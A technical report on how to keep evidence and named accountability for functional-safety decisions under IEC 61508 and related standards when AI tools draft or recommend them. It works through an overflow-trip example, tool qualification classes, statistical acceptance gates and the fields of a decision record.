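# Records and named accountability for functional-safety decisions made with AI support

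## Functional safety and where AI enters its decisions

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly when needed. A system that shuts a valve before a storage tank overflows protects people only if it acts in time, whereas a wall around the tank protects them without having to act. Engineers who design and run such systems mostly work from IEC 61508, a general standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), or from a sector standard based on it, such as IEC 61511 for the process industry. These standards require a long series of decisions, from which hazards to consider to how often to test a valve. AI tools can now supply analysis for some of these decisions, draft them or recommend an answer. If a person then approves the decision, it is an AI-supported decision.

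### A tank and its trip

Suppose a tank fills with flammable liquid from a pipeline, and an ordinary control system stops the flow at the working level. The company fits a separate protection system in case that control fails. A sensor measures the level, a logic unit compares the reading with a limit, and a valve shuts off the inflow. Closing the valve at high level is the safety function, an action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. Engineers often call this action a trip. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), repeats IEC's definition, which ties each safety function to one specific hazardous event. "Close the inlet valve at 90% level to prevent overflow" would therefore meet the definition, while "Protect the tank" is too vague.

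How reliable must the trip be? Suppose, with figures invented for the purpose, that the ordinary control fails and the level climbs past the limit once in ten years, and that the company will tolerate an overflow no more than once in 2,000 years. The trip may then fail on at most one occasion in 200, a probability of 0.005. IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four bands, the safety integrity levels (SIL). For a function that the plant needs no more than once a year, the bands run as follows:

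- SIL 1: a probability of failure on demand from 0.1 down to 0.01
- SIL 2: from 0.01 down to 0.001
- SIL 3: from 0.001 down to 0.0001
- SIL 4: from 0.0001 down to 0.00001

The tank needs a SIL 2 trip. (For functions in frequent or continuous use the standard counts dangerous failures per hour instead.)

A valve that stands open for years can seize without anyone noticing, and only a test will show it. If hidden failures arrive at a constant rate λ, and a thorough test every T years finds and repairs them, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly λT/2, because a failure stays hidden for half the interval on average. With λ at 0.01 per year, a yearly test gives 0.005 and the trip just meets its target. Testing every two years raises the figure to 0.01, which means an overflow once in 1,000 years instead of 2,000. A bypass, which takes the trip out of service while a technician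 works on the sensor, for example, is worse because the trip is then certain to fail. About 44 hours of bypass in a year add another 0.005 to the average, unless someone guards the level by other means. Decisions about test intervals and bypasses can therefore undo what the designers achieved, even though they don't look like design work.

A trip can fail because of mistakes as well as worn parts. If an engineer enters the wrong limit in the logic unit, the trip will fail in the same way every time, and a new sensor will not help. This is a systematic failure, which has a definite cause that only a change to the design, the procedure or the documents can remove. An error that an AI tool introduces into a specification and a reviewer misses belongs in this category, and testing the valve every month would not reveal it.

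### The decisions, and what a tool can add to them

IEC 61508 organises functional-safety work into a safety lifecycle. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the voting draft of Part 1 of the standard's third edition, divides this lifecycle into sixteen phases, from concept through hazard analysis, allocation of requirements, realisation, operation and modification to decommissioning. It covers verification, functional safety assessment and audit in separate clauses. Six decisions in the lifecycle recur at almost any plant, and an AI tool can contribute to each.

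| Decision | What someone must settle for the tank | What an AI tool can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Which events count: overflow, certainly, but perhaps also overpressure or the wrong liquid | Candidate hazards from drawings, earlier analyses and incident reports; a draft worksheet |
| SIL assignment | How often the trip will face a demand, how bad an overflow would be, how much risk is tolerable | Failure frequencies from plant history; a draft calculation with a proposed SIL |
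| Design approval | Whether this sensor, logic unit and valve meet the specification | Draft requirements, logic code or test cases; a comparison of design and specification |
| Change approval | Whether the trip is still adequate after a new pump or a higher level limit | A list of the functions and documents that the change affects; a draft impact analysis |
| Bypass | Whether the trip may go out of service, for how long, and with what in its place | A summary of the plant's condition and of other bypasses in force; a suggested time limit |
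| Test interval | Whether a test may wait | Failure rates from test records; a forecast of the valve's condition; a recommended date |

The table lists possible contributions without rating their quality, which depends on the tool and the task. There is reason to expect problems in hazard identification, which is largely a search for rare but real behaviour. ISO/IEC warns that a machine-learnt model goes wrong where its training data lacks important cases, and that continuing to reinforce a model with common cases can steer it away from rare but real behaviour. A missing hazard is also harder for a reviewer to catch than a wrong number, because there is nothing on the page to query.

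A wrong number can also affect much of the later work. If a tool takes its failure frequency from a different type of plant, it might report that the tank's ordinary control fails once in a hundred years. The permitted probability of failure would then rise from 0.005 to 0.05, and the proposed level would drop from SIL 2 to SIL 1. Every later document could be consistent with SIL 1, and the designers, testers and maintenance planners could all do their work correctly for a level that was wrong.

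Bypass decisions raise a different difficulty because the AI tool may not have all the relevant information. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, notes that AI generally draws conclusions only from its input data and may lack awareness of the wider situation. For example, the night-shift supervisor may know that the standby pump has been making an odd noise, but the tool's recommendation will not take this into account unless someone has entered it in a system the tool can access.

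### AI inside the safety function and AI beside the people deciding

ISO/IEC separates three uses of AI: inside a safety function, for example to recognise a person in front of a machine and stop the machine; in controlling equipment that conventional safety functions guard; and in designing and developing safety functions. AI inside a safety function acts directly on equipment, for example by moving a valve, and nobody has time to object. When AI helps with design, it produces a document or a piece of code, which a person can question, correct or refuse before anything depends on it. The rest of this report covers AI that supports people in this way, at the design stage or later.

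The technical report also grades how close the AI comes to the safety function:

- Levels A1 and A2 cover AI within the safety-related system itself, with A1 for cases where the AI can make the function's decisions automatically.
- Levels B1 and B2 cover AI in use only during development, such as an offline support tool.
- Level C covers AI that is no part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
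- Level D covers AI that engineers have separated well enough for it to have no effect.

A tool that drafts the logic for the tank's trip fits level B. No level clearly fits a tool that recommends postponing the valve test, because the report's scope refers to design and development and the trip has been in service for years. Level C seems closest, though the ISO/IEC example for that level is an AI technique that changes how often the plant needs the safety system to act, whereas a late test changes the chance that the system will respond. The report also gives no method for using AI in inherently safe design, such as choosing a smaller tank, or in information for end users. The most detailed published scheme for AI in functional safety therefore covers the first half of the table above much better than the second.

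If a maintenance system moves test dates itself and the planner only receives the new calendar, the change is not an AI-supported decision in the sense used here, because nobody approved it. A company may start with a system that only recommends dates and drift into this arrangement without choosing it.

### Where the standards stand in December 2026

IEC published the second edition of IEC 61508 in 2010 and circulated a draft of the third for vote in February 2025. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the catalogue entry for Part 1, lists the new edition as still in development, with voting on the final text closing on 13 November 2026. Voting on Part 2, which covers hardware, closes the same day. For Part 3, which covers software, the latest recorded step is that IEC registered the final draft on 1 June. The 61508 Association's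 *Standards Development*, a page from an industry group that takes part in the British committee work, puts publication in early 2027. Anyone who signs a decision in December 2026 should therefore expect to be working to the 2010 edition and should check IEC's webstore before citing the new one.

The new edition deals with AI through "software technology classes", an idea that comes from TR 5469. In that report, class I means technology that engineers can develop and review with existing functional safety standards. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the British standards body's page for comments on Part 1, the standard applies as it stands to class I software, but applies to class II only together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope makes no such provision for class III software, although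 the SIL concept can still apply to the hardware that runs it. These provisions concern software that forms part of a safety system or helps to build one. IEC's summary of the changes to Part 1 mentions a clause on human factors and another on security, but none on AI.

Part 3 of the standard covers support tools. According to BSI's page, its scope includes tools that engineers use to develop and configure a safety-related system, such as design, testing and configuration management tools. The standard grades these tools by what their errors could do. An AI tool that writes trip logic falls within that scope, but one that advises on a bypass may not, because it neither develops nor configures anything. The people who grant the bypass must still meet the standard's requirements for operation and maintenance, whatever software they consulted. The rules for operating decisions therefore cover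 this use of AI more clearly than the rules for tools do.

TS 22440 is the intended successor to TR 5469 and has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. BSI describes a joint working group of IEC's functional safety specialists and the ISO/IEC committee on AI. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, includes the use of AI to "design, develop and verify" safety-related functions. TR 5469 mentioned only design and development, so the new text would also cover a tool that checks an engineer's work. The most advanced part on record is Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a committee draft on which comments closed on 11 April 2026. Until the series is published, the new IEC 61508 will refer readers with class II software to requirements that are not yet available.

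IEC 61511 is the standard that would govern the tank in a process plant. IEC sells an "IEC 61511:2026", but IEC's *Functional safety* (2026) shows that this is a pack of existing documents dated from 2016 to 2020. IEC's *Functional safety* (2024) lists the same five documents under the earlier year, so the 2026 pack is a reissue, and a decision record that cites "the 2026 edition" would cite an edition that does not exist. Part 1 in the pack is still the 2016 text with its 2017 amendment.

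None of these documents yet fully explains how to show that an AI-supported decision was sound. For AI in safety-related systems generally, IET says the methods differ so much from those in conventional safety standards that developers will have to fill the gap with other safety arguments. It also recommends configuration management, which means tracking exactly which version of everything was in use, and extends it to data, algorithms and AI application tools. For a supporting tool, that would mean knowing which version produced the recommendation for the later test date, and from which data.

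### The evidence pack

An evidence pack is the indexed set of decision records, supporting evidence and argument that an assessor receives for one decision or a group of decisions. A decision record is the stored account of a single decision, including what the AI contributed and what the person did with it. The standards use other terms. IEC 61508 has requirements for "documentation", and the 2025 draft adds an example structure that arranges documents by lifecycle phase and groups them into sets for different users. Elsewhere, engineers use "safety case" for a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A "technical file" is what a manufacturer keeps to show that a product meets the rules for sale. These usually cover a whole system or product. An evidence pack is smaller and can draw on any of them, so a company does not need a second archive.

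The pack has to make sense to a reader who was not involved in the decision. For example, an AI tool might recommend postponing the tank's valve test by a year, and a maintenance manager might approve. If the tank overflows eighteen months later, an investigator will want to know what the company decided and on what basis, who had the authority to decide it, and what anyone checked before approving it. She will not need to know everything about the plant or the model.

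## Deciding what the AI may do and what proof that requires

An investigator will look for a check that suits what the AI tool did, and one tool can do very different tasks. If it copies a valve's test dates out of a database, someone can easily verify them line by line, but its judgement that the valve can safely wait another year is harder to verify. Tan, in the October 2026 preprint *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, therefore chooses an arrangement for each piece of work instead of deciding whether to trust a tool in general.

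### Splitting a decision into units

Tan calls these pieces workflow units. A unit should be small enough for one arrangement to suit all of it. Its record should also state its assumptions about the inputs, because no guarantee holds if the inputs are wrong. The decision to postpone the tank's valve test could be split into the following units, chosen so that each of Tan's six arrangements appears once.

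| Arrangement | Unit in the valve-test decision | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check: ordinary software admits the AI output only if it passes fixed tests | Collecting the valve's test records from several databases | Every admitted output passes the tests, if the checking software is sound | Whether the tests cover everything that matters, such as a missing record |
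| Statistically calibrated gate: software admits outputs that score above a threshold set on labelled samples | Sorting free-text work orders into valve failures and other faults | At a stated confidence, a limit on the error rate among accepted outputs and a minimum share accepted | Whether any particular output is right |
| Human judgement with AI advice | Judging whether the valve's condition allows a delay | An authorised person made the judgement, with the AI material labelled as advice | Whether the judgement is right |
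| Human acceptance of an AI draft | Writing the justification | No draft leaves the unit without an authorised person's recorded acceptance | Whether the accepted draft is right |
| Established tool kept | Calculating the probability of failure on demand | The existing tool produces the result, within the range for which there is validation evidence | Whether the calculation suits the question |
| No AI | Inspecting the valve on site | No AI output contributes | How well the person did the work |

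Software may admit the first two outputs without anyone reading them. A person still approves the postponement itself, so it remains an AI-supported decision.

Tan's procedure reaches an arrangement through a fixed order of questions:

1. Does an established tool already do this work, so that AI would add nothing worthwhile? If so, keep the tool.
2. Can AI contribute something useful, and do the rules permit it? If not, use no AI.
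3. May an AI output itself become the finished product of the unit? If not, the AI only advises.
4. Is there an approved, checkable version of the requirement and working software to check it? If so, use the deterministic check.
5. Failing that, is there a properly calibrated gate? If so, use the gate.
6. Otherwise an authorised person must accept or reject each draft.

Only a mechanism that already exists counts. A company that plans to write checking software next year should record that as a target and use human acceptance until the software is in place. If some of the evidence for an arrangement is missing, for example because nobody has named the authorised person, the unit isn't ready and the company continues with its existing process without AI. The company should also decide in advance what happens to a rejected output. It can have the AI try again, do the work manually or refer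 it to an expert, but it needs separate evidence of the quality of the route it chooses.

Human acceptance comes last in the procedure because it needs the least machinery, but it isn't necessarily the safest choice. It guarantees that an authorized person signs, but it gives no error rate, and that person may follow the AI's draft too readily (automation bias). Tan declines to rank the six arrangements because a logical guarantee, a statistical one and a rule about who signs have no common scale.

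Splitting the work can leave part of the requirement unchecked. Suppose the software compares the test records with their source and the maintenance manager looks only at the valve's condition. If someone has fitted a different actuator, the old records may no longer describe the valve, and neither unit of work includes checking for that. Somebody therefore has to check that the units together cover the whole requirement. Tan treats this as a separate obligation that a person must judge and approve, because it can't in general be proved.

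### Four kinds of evidence

Each arrangement depends on conditions, such as sound checking software or a reviewer with real authority. Tan records every condition with one of four kinds of evidence:

- **Proof:** a mathematical demonstration, for example that a checking program accepts only tables that meet its rules.
- **Empirical:** data with statistical uncertainty, such as error rates on a labelled sample of work orders.
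- **Organisational:** a recorded decision by someone with the authority to make it, such as the appointment of the maintenance manager as approver.
- **Engineering:** an assumption that review, testing or past use supports without proving it.

Only a proof settles its condition completely. The other three kinds of evidence leave a condition "satisfied with stated evidence", which an assessor can still dispute. Labelling the evidence also shows when organisational evidence has been used in place of empirical evidence, which is common. For example, a manager's signature is good organisational evidence that the company approved a tool, but it provides no empirical evidence of how often the tool is wrong.

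### The requirement and its checkable version

A deterministic check needs a rule that software can evaluate, and engineers rarely write requirements that way. The requirement for the valve might be "the trip must remain adequate until the next test". A checkable version could be "λT/2 must not exceed 0.005, with λ taken from the last five years of records". The valve might pass this rule even though the tank now holds a more corrosive liquid, because the rule doesn't take the liquid into account.

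An accepted output may therefore still fail the requirement for two reasons. The checkable version may not capture the requirement, or the software may not implement the checkable version, perhaps because somebody entered the interval in months where the formula expects years. A proof can sometimes show that the software implements the checkable version, but it generally can't show that the checkable version captures a requirement written in ordinary language. Engineers have to support that second claim by tracing each clause, trying test cases or having a second person derive the rule independently.

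Approving the checkable rule is a decision to use it, and Tan insists that approval doesn't prove the rule represents the requirement. The approval should therefore name the rule's scope and version. If someone later changes the rule, every check that depends on it needs to be reviewed again.

### What a statistical gate costs

For work orders, the company might accept a gate if no more than 1% of the accepted classifications are wrong. Suppose the engineers fix the gate first, then draw independent samples and find no error among k accepted outputs. If the true error rate were η, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − η)^k. The company can claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most 1% once this chance falls to 5% or less:

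0.99^k ≤ 0.05, so k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

It therefore needs 299 accepted outputs. For a limit of 0.1%, the same calculation gives 2,995. Dividing three by the tolerated error rate gives approximately the same result.

These figures are minimums and count only accepted outputs. If a gate accepts 60% of the work orders, the engineers would need about 500 labelled samples to get 299 accepted ones. A single error among the accepted outputs raises the requirement for the 1% claim from 299 to 473. If the engineers adjust the threshold after looking at the samples, the simple formula no longer applies. Tan also includes a minimum acceptance share so that a gate can't succeed by rejecting everything, and this share needs its own confidence limit.

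The method fails for a one-off decision because there is nothing to sample. For example, whether a particular tank's overflow trip needs SIL 2 is decided once, for one plant with its own history. The 299 assignments for other tanks can't be treated as samples from the same population unless someone can show that they are. Tan refuses to use subjective probabilities instead. Most decisions about SIL and bypasses will therefore fall outside the statistical arrangement, while routine sorting and extraction may fit it.

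The guarantee doesn't carry over to an updated model, because the 299 outputs came from the old version and the new one may have a different error rate. A plant with 40 new work orders a month would need more than seven months to collect another 299, even if the gate accepted them all. If the supplier replaced the model every six months, the plant would never finish before the next update. It could finish sooner by running the new version on old work orders that engineers have already sorted, provided these still resemble the new ones. This works for sorting because the right category doesn't depend on the model, but if the tool writes summaries, an engineer has to judge each new summary.

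Even a sound 1% limit doesn't show that the company should use the gate, because the staff may have done better. Tan derives a comparison for recurring work. Let a be the share of cases that the gate accepts, q the staff's error rate on those same cases, e the gate's error rate by the checkable rule, and g the rate at which accepted outputs satisfy the rule but miss the real requirement. The share of correct results then improves by at least

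a × (q − e − g)

With a at 60%, q at 4% and both e and g at 1%, the gain is at least 1.2 percentage points. If the staff err on only 1% of the accepted cases, the formula no longer guarantees any gain. Their error rate could easily be that low, since a gate tends to accept the easy cases. The result also holds only if staff handle the rejected cases as well as they did before, although they may now have seen a wrong AI answer first. The rate g is the hardest to estimate, because it measures errors that the rule doesn't catch.

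### The wing-spar study

Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing spar. The work split into 17 units. One relied on a deterministic check of an AI output, six on established tools, four on human acceptance of AI drafts and six on human judgement with AI advice. Tan fixed the arrangements, criteria and tool versions before the run.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the program that generates the spar's geometry. The model had no access to the checking software or to a reference program that an engineer had adopted. The checking software compared the shape the program produced with an approved specification. In earlier tests, this software had rejected all fifteen deliberately altered geometries, including one with a hole 1 mm out of place. The AI's program passed all 23 checks at the first attempt. If it had failed, the model would have had up to two more attempts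 before an engineer's own program was used. Tan notes that one success doesn't show how often the model would succeed.

The later stress results show more clearly what the framework adds. At the highest load, the stress measure for the flange was 246.5 MPa, a little over half of the 469 MPa limit. The criteria also required the figure to settle as the computer model became finer, changing by no more than 5% between the last two versions. It had risen from 182.6 MPa, a change of 25.9%. The evaluation software therefore did not mark any of the four stress criteria as passed, and Tan referred them to engineering judgement. The buckling results were stable and comfortably above their threshold, so they passed.

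The failure also showed that the approved rule did not fully match the requirement. The rule excluded an area around the spar's clamped root, where Tan expected unreliable local peaks, but the troublesome peak appeared at the tip. A calculation after the verdict suggested that the flange was stable away from its ends. Tan recorded this without changing the rule or the verdict. A company that lets its engineers revise a criterion after seeing the result loses the protection of having fixed it in advance, whether or not it uses AI.

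The study provides modest evidence. Tan designed the framework, approved the criteria, reviewed the checking software and made all the engineering judgements. The study had one run, no independent assessor and no comparison with an all-human process. None of the 17 units used a statistical gate or dealt with a safety function. The study shows that someone can apply the method to a real analysis from start to finish, but it does not establish whether decisions become safer.

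Tan's audit of an earlier record of the same analysis, from April 2026, may be more useful to a company with existing AI-supported decisions. None of the record's 22 items had all the evidence its arrangement required. Some checks appeared in the record as formal or statistical verification, but the surviving evidence showed only that a person had made a judgement, which nobody had recorded as such. The engineering may have been good, but a later reader couldn't have established that from the record.

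### How the standards classify tools

Functional-safety standards graded software tools long before language models appeared. They start from the tool and the harm its errors could do, whereas Tan starts from the work. In *IEC 61508*, a presentation for the certification company UL Solutions, EL-Sayed (2024) describes three classes of off-line support tool in the standard's 2010 edition. Off-line tools help engineers develop the system but don't run as part of it.

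- T1 tools produce nothing that can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code of the safety system. Examples are a text editor and a requirements tool that generates no code.
- T2 tools help to test or verify the design or code. An error can hide a defect but can't create one in the executable software.
- T3 tools produce output that can contribute to the executable code. A compiler is the usual example.

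Qualification means showing that a tool is fit for its intended use. The company must justify its choice of tool in every class, and for T3 it also needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. EL-Sayed criticises the treatment of T1 because an engineer can place a requirements tool in that class based on its description. The standard then requires no qualification and no analysis of what the tool's errors could do, even if those errors affect safety.

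Under Part 8 of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, the user of a tool assesses whether its errors could matter to safety (tool impact, or TI) and how confident they can be that someone will prevent or detect those errors (TD). These give a tool confidence level from TCL1 to TCL3, with TCL3 requiring the most confidence in the tool. In aviation, as Tan explains, DO-330 sets a qualification level based on the tool's possible effect on the software lifecycle and the criticality of the software it supports. A tool can therefore need a different level on a different project. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) describes qualification as specific to an application and fully the user's responsibility, although a supplier can provide much of the evidence.

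The third edition of IEC 61508 will move closer to the automotive approach. The draft scheme that EL-Sayed presents has three impact classes. Tools in the lowest class, whose errors have negligible impact compared with human errors, need no qualification. For the other two, the user combines the impact class with the function's importance for safety, rated from one to four, and the means of detecting errors. The result is one of four usage levels, each with its own list of evidence. IEC's 2025 voting draft of Part 3 puts this approach in a normative annex, so its rules would bind users of the standard. A later list of changes, in Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, also includes new requirements for these tools. The numbers could still change before publication.

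### Classifying a hazard-analysis assistant

Suppose the tank's engineers use an AI assistant to draft the list of hazards, and it omits the delivery of the wrong liquid. Nobody then specifies a safety function for that event. T1 is the most natural class for the assistant in the 2010 edition, since it generates no code, and the standard would then require hardly any evidence about it. T2 fits badly, because the assistant isn't testing anything. One could argue for T3 because a missing hazard indirectly shapes the code. When a classification depends on such an argument, the company should base it on the consequence of an error, which here is as serious as a fault in a compiler and probably harder to find.

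The automotive scheme leads to that answer more directly. The assistant's errors clearly matter, and if no one else looks for hazards, the chance of detecting an omission is low, so the assistant is classified as TCL3. In Tan's terms, the deterministic check is ruled out because no software can check that a hazard list is complete, and the statistical gate fails because the analysis is done only once. The engineers can accept or reject the assistant's draft, or produce their own list and treat the assistant's suggestions as advice.

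An independent check can change the result considerably. For tools that generate output which can introduce errors into a safety function, EL-Sayed gives these minimum usage levels from the draft third edition:

| Importance for safety | Errors found on the tool's own input or output | Errors found on data derived from it | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | none | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
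| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If the company treats the hazard assistant as such a tool for a function of importance 4, an effective check of its list would reduce the level from 4 to 1. At level 4, the draft highly recommends evidence of how the supplier designed the tool's modules and tested them with measured coverage. A supplier of a large language model is unlikely to have this evidence in a suitable form. At level 1, the highly recommended items are user documentation and a usage plan with a classification, and a company can manage both. In the 2010 edition, the same check does not change the class, because T1 to T3 depend on what the tool produces, not on who checks that output.

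The reduction is justified only if the check can find omissions, and reading through the assistant's list rarely finds them. It is better for a team to prepare its own list before seeing the assistant's and then compare the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant and the team each miss one relevant hazard in ten. If their omissions are unrelated, they will both miss the same one in a hundred. If the team misses half of the hazards that the assistant misses, they will both miss one in twenty, five times as many.

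A second language model is a doubtful substitute for the team. Tan cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. The errors of larger, more accurate models were highly correlated even between providers. Duplicate tools work better where outputs can be compared exactly. *Making ProB compatible with SWI-Prolog* (2022) describes how this works for ProB, a verification tool that railway companies use. A second, independent implementation of its programming language runs the same analysis, and engineers may rely on the result only if both outputs match. Two hazard lists will rarely match word for word, and even if they did, both could omit the same hazard.

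Some of the work suits ordinary software. A program can confirm that the worksheet has an entry for every vessel and pipe on the drawing, and for every standard prompt such as "more flow" or "wrong material". This would catch a tool that skipped the inlet line, but not one that gave a poor answer for it.

Instructions to an AI hazard analyst help less than they seem to. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) requires the tool to give a confidence level and supporting reasons for each hazard it generates, flag every standard it cites for verification, and state that a domain expert should review the analysis. It also forbids presenting the output as ready for certification. These rules are sensible for the hazards the tool lists, but reviewers can't tell from the confidence levels whether it has missed any.

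### Tools that vary and suppliers that update them

AbsInt, a supplier of code-analysis tools, notes that IEC 61508 requires a T2 or T3 tool to have a specification defining its behaviour. A compiler can meet this requirement. A language model may give different answers to the same question, and its supplier can specify the format of an answer much more easily than its content. Testing the model once on a set of examples therefore shows less than the same test would for a compiler.

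The deterministic check avoids much of this difficulty. If the checking software is sound, it doesn't matter whether the AI's output varies or which model produced it, because a wrong output fails the tests. The company can focus its qualification effort on the checking software, which is a conventional program with a fixed specification. Where such a check is possible, it is probably the most practical way to fit a changing AI tool into the existing rules. It is still limited by the gap between the rule it applies and the requirement, and it can cover only the simplest part of the hazard assistant's work.

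Updates make the rules harder still to meet, because each new version of an off-line support tool must be qualified, according to EL-Sayed's summary of the 2010 edition. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that qualification is lengthy and expensive while language models advance quickly. A good record of past use doesn't remove the problem, because it belongs to the version people used. Relying on past operation can also require a very long record. In EL-Sayed's example, showing an expected million hours before failure at 95% confidence takes three million hours without a failure. The statistical gate uses the same rule of three.

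The user may not be able to confirm which version is running. Tan recorded the model requested for the wing-spar study, but the supplier's interface didn't return an identifier for the model that ran and had no way to enforce the planned reasoning setting. The checking software made this harmless for the geometry. With an assistant whose output only a person reviews, the company couldn't be sure its evidence described the tool in use.

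Computer&Automation's *AI Tool for Safety Engineering* reports that Neuron Automation's engineering environment offers AI support and is certified as a T3-qualified tool for applications up to SIL 3. A buyer should ask whether the certificate covers the AI functions, which version it covers and what happens to it when the model changes.

The new edition won't settle these questions by itself. In IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3, the only requirements on the use of AI are references in the scope to outside guidance. Tan's method classifies the work, whether or not a standard recognises the tool, so it can help even with a tool that the standard's tool rules may not cover, such as one that advises on a bypass.

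Until there are better rules, a company can stay on one model version where the supplier allows it and keep a set of past cases with agreed answers. When the version changes, engineers should rerun those cases before anyone relies on the tool again. If the results are worse, or if nobody can tell what changed, the affected units should return to the plant's previous process. Human review can continue after an update without new statistics, but reviewers will have learnt the old version's typical mistakes, and the new version may make different ones.

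## What to record for each decision

A technician needs to replace a tank's level sensor, and the overflow trip has to be out of service while she works. A maintenance tool built on a language model summarises the plant's condition and suggests bypassing the trip for twelve hours while an operator watches a second gauge. The shift supervisor reads the summary and approves eight hours. The decision record should show someone reading it a year later why he allowed the bypass at all and why he chose eight hours.

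### What the documentation clause requires

Clause 5 of IEC 61508-1 sets out the purposes of documentation but does not list what a decision record should contain. A draft of the first edition (IEC, 1997) requires enough information for people to carry out and verify the later phases of the lifecycle, manage functional safety, and assess it. The documentation clause has the same number in the 2010 edition, and the 2025 draft of the third edition repeats the clause's objectives almost word for word. Anyone who quotes the clause in a record should use the 2010 wording.

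Each purpose serves a reader who needs particular information. The next shift needs to know what the supervisor decided, which equipment the decision covers and what conditions apply. The safety manager needs to know who approved the bypass and when to review it. An assessor needs the data, the AI's contribution, the checks and the reasons for the decision.

The 1997 draft also requires documents to be accurate, concise and easy to understand, with version numbers and an index. It can be hard to keep a record both concise and complete, because an AI tool may produce twelve pages for a decision that needs one page. A short front sheet with attachments solves most of this problem. The attachments can be database entries, since the draft notes that its requirements concern information rather than physical documents.

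According to another note in IEC's draft, which is almost thirty years old, a company may need specific procedures to control versions of documentation produced by automatic tools. This applies well to AI tools. Maintenance software could, for example, generate a new summary each time someone opens the page, so an investigator who opened it a year later would read a text that the supervisor never saw.

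### The fields of a decision record

The following fields cover the three purposes and add what is specific to AI.

| Field | Question someone may ask later | What the company loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options | What did the company have to decide, and what else could it have done? | Nobody can tell whether anyone considered stopping the inflow instead |
| System and configuration | Which equipment did the decision cover, and in what state? | Someone may apply the approval to a different sensor or program version |
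| Input data with versions | Which facts were available, and how old were they? | An investigator can't separate poor judgement from poor data |
| Assumptions | What did people accept without checking? | Nobody notices when an assumption stops being true |
| AI model and settings | Which system produced the recommendation? | If a version turns out to be faulty, the company can't find the other decisions it supported |
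| Prompt and retrieved documents | What material did the AI have? | An omission could come from the model or from a missing document, and nobody can tell which |
| Full output | What did the AI recommend, and with what warnings? | The AI's contribution becomes a matter of memory |
| What the reviewer saw | Which part of the output was in front of the person? | An investigator may blame the reviewer for missing a warning that never appeared on the screen |
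| Checks made | What did someone verify, and against what? | "Reviewed" could mean an hour of calculation or a glance |
| Changes and disagreements | Where did people depart from the AI or from each other? | Independent judgement looks the same as automatic acceptance |
| Reasons | Why did the approver accept this option? | People supply reasons afterwards, when they know how things turned out |
| Approval | Who accepted the decision, when, and with what authority? | Nobody knows whom to ask |
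| Conditions | What had to stay true, or what did someone have to do? | The bypass may continue after the operator has left the gauge |
| Reopening events | What should make someone look at the decision again? | The decision stays in force after the basis for it has gone |

The record needs separate fields for the tool's full output and what the reviewer saw, because software often shows only a summary. The full output might include a warning that the second gauge is overdue for calibration, while the screen shows only a recommended time and a green mark. If the company stores only the full output, the supervisor will appear to have ignored the warning. A saved image of the screen would show that the warning wasn't displayed there. A log of the pages he opened also helps, though it can't show that he read them.

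A check also depends on the material available to it. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a series of automatic safety checks built around a small language model. The final check's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5% when it was not given the evidence from earlier stages. That check was a program, so the figures don't measure how much a supervisor's accuracy would fall, but people probably wouldn't do well without the evidence either.

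Zhou and colleagues record the responsibility, policy, evidence and outcome for every decision their system makes, including decisions to let something through. A plant should likewise keep a record when the supervisor accepts the AI's recommendation unchanged. Otherwise the records will contain only disagreements, and nobody can work out how often staff follow the AI.

Writing only "reviewed" is not enough to record a check. Tan points out that having people review every AI contribution does not by itself record who checked what, or against which specification. An entry such as "Compared the second gauge with a manual measurement; difference 1 cm" takes little longer to write, and an assessor can use it.

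Assumptions are most useful as numbers with a source. IEC's draft requires procedures for comparing demand and failure rates in operation with the rates that the designers assumed. For example, the SIL record for the tank might assume that the trip will face a demand once in ten years. If it then faces two in three years, is that bad luck or a wrong assumption? If demands arrive independently at the assumed rate, the chance of two or more in three years is

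1 − e^(−0.3) × (1 + 0.3) ≈ 0.04

A 4% chance is low enough to justify reopening the SIL decision. If nobody had recorded the assumed rate, people would probably have seen the second demand as just another successful trip.

The reopening field should list who watches for each event and where the event would show up, because an entry such as "Review if circumstances change" doesn't assign anyone a task.

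### Reconstruction and replay

An investigator always needs to reconstruct the decision, which means establishing from records what people knew at the time, what the AI recommended, what someone checked and what they decided. Replay, which means running the same AI system again on the same inputs to see whether it gives the same output, is sometimes a useful addition. But a company should store the original output rather than plan to rely on replay.

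One reason is that replay covers only the AI's part. It can't show which page the supervisor opened or why he reduced the time. A matching result also doesn't show that the recommendation was sound. Tan notes that fixed versions and inputs can make a tool's output repeatable without making it valid. For example, a tool that works from an outdated drawing may give the same wrong answer every time.

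The other reason is that replay often fails, even when someone has kept the prompt.

Language models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) by a weighted random draw (sampling). A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the most likely tokens. If a tool recommends twelve hours in 70% of runs and a shorter time in the other 30%, there is only a 58% chance (0.7² + 0.3²) that two runs will both recommend twelve hours or both recommend a shorter time. A different answer on replay is therefore not proof that anyone altered the record.

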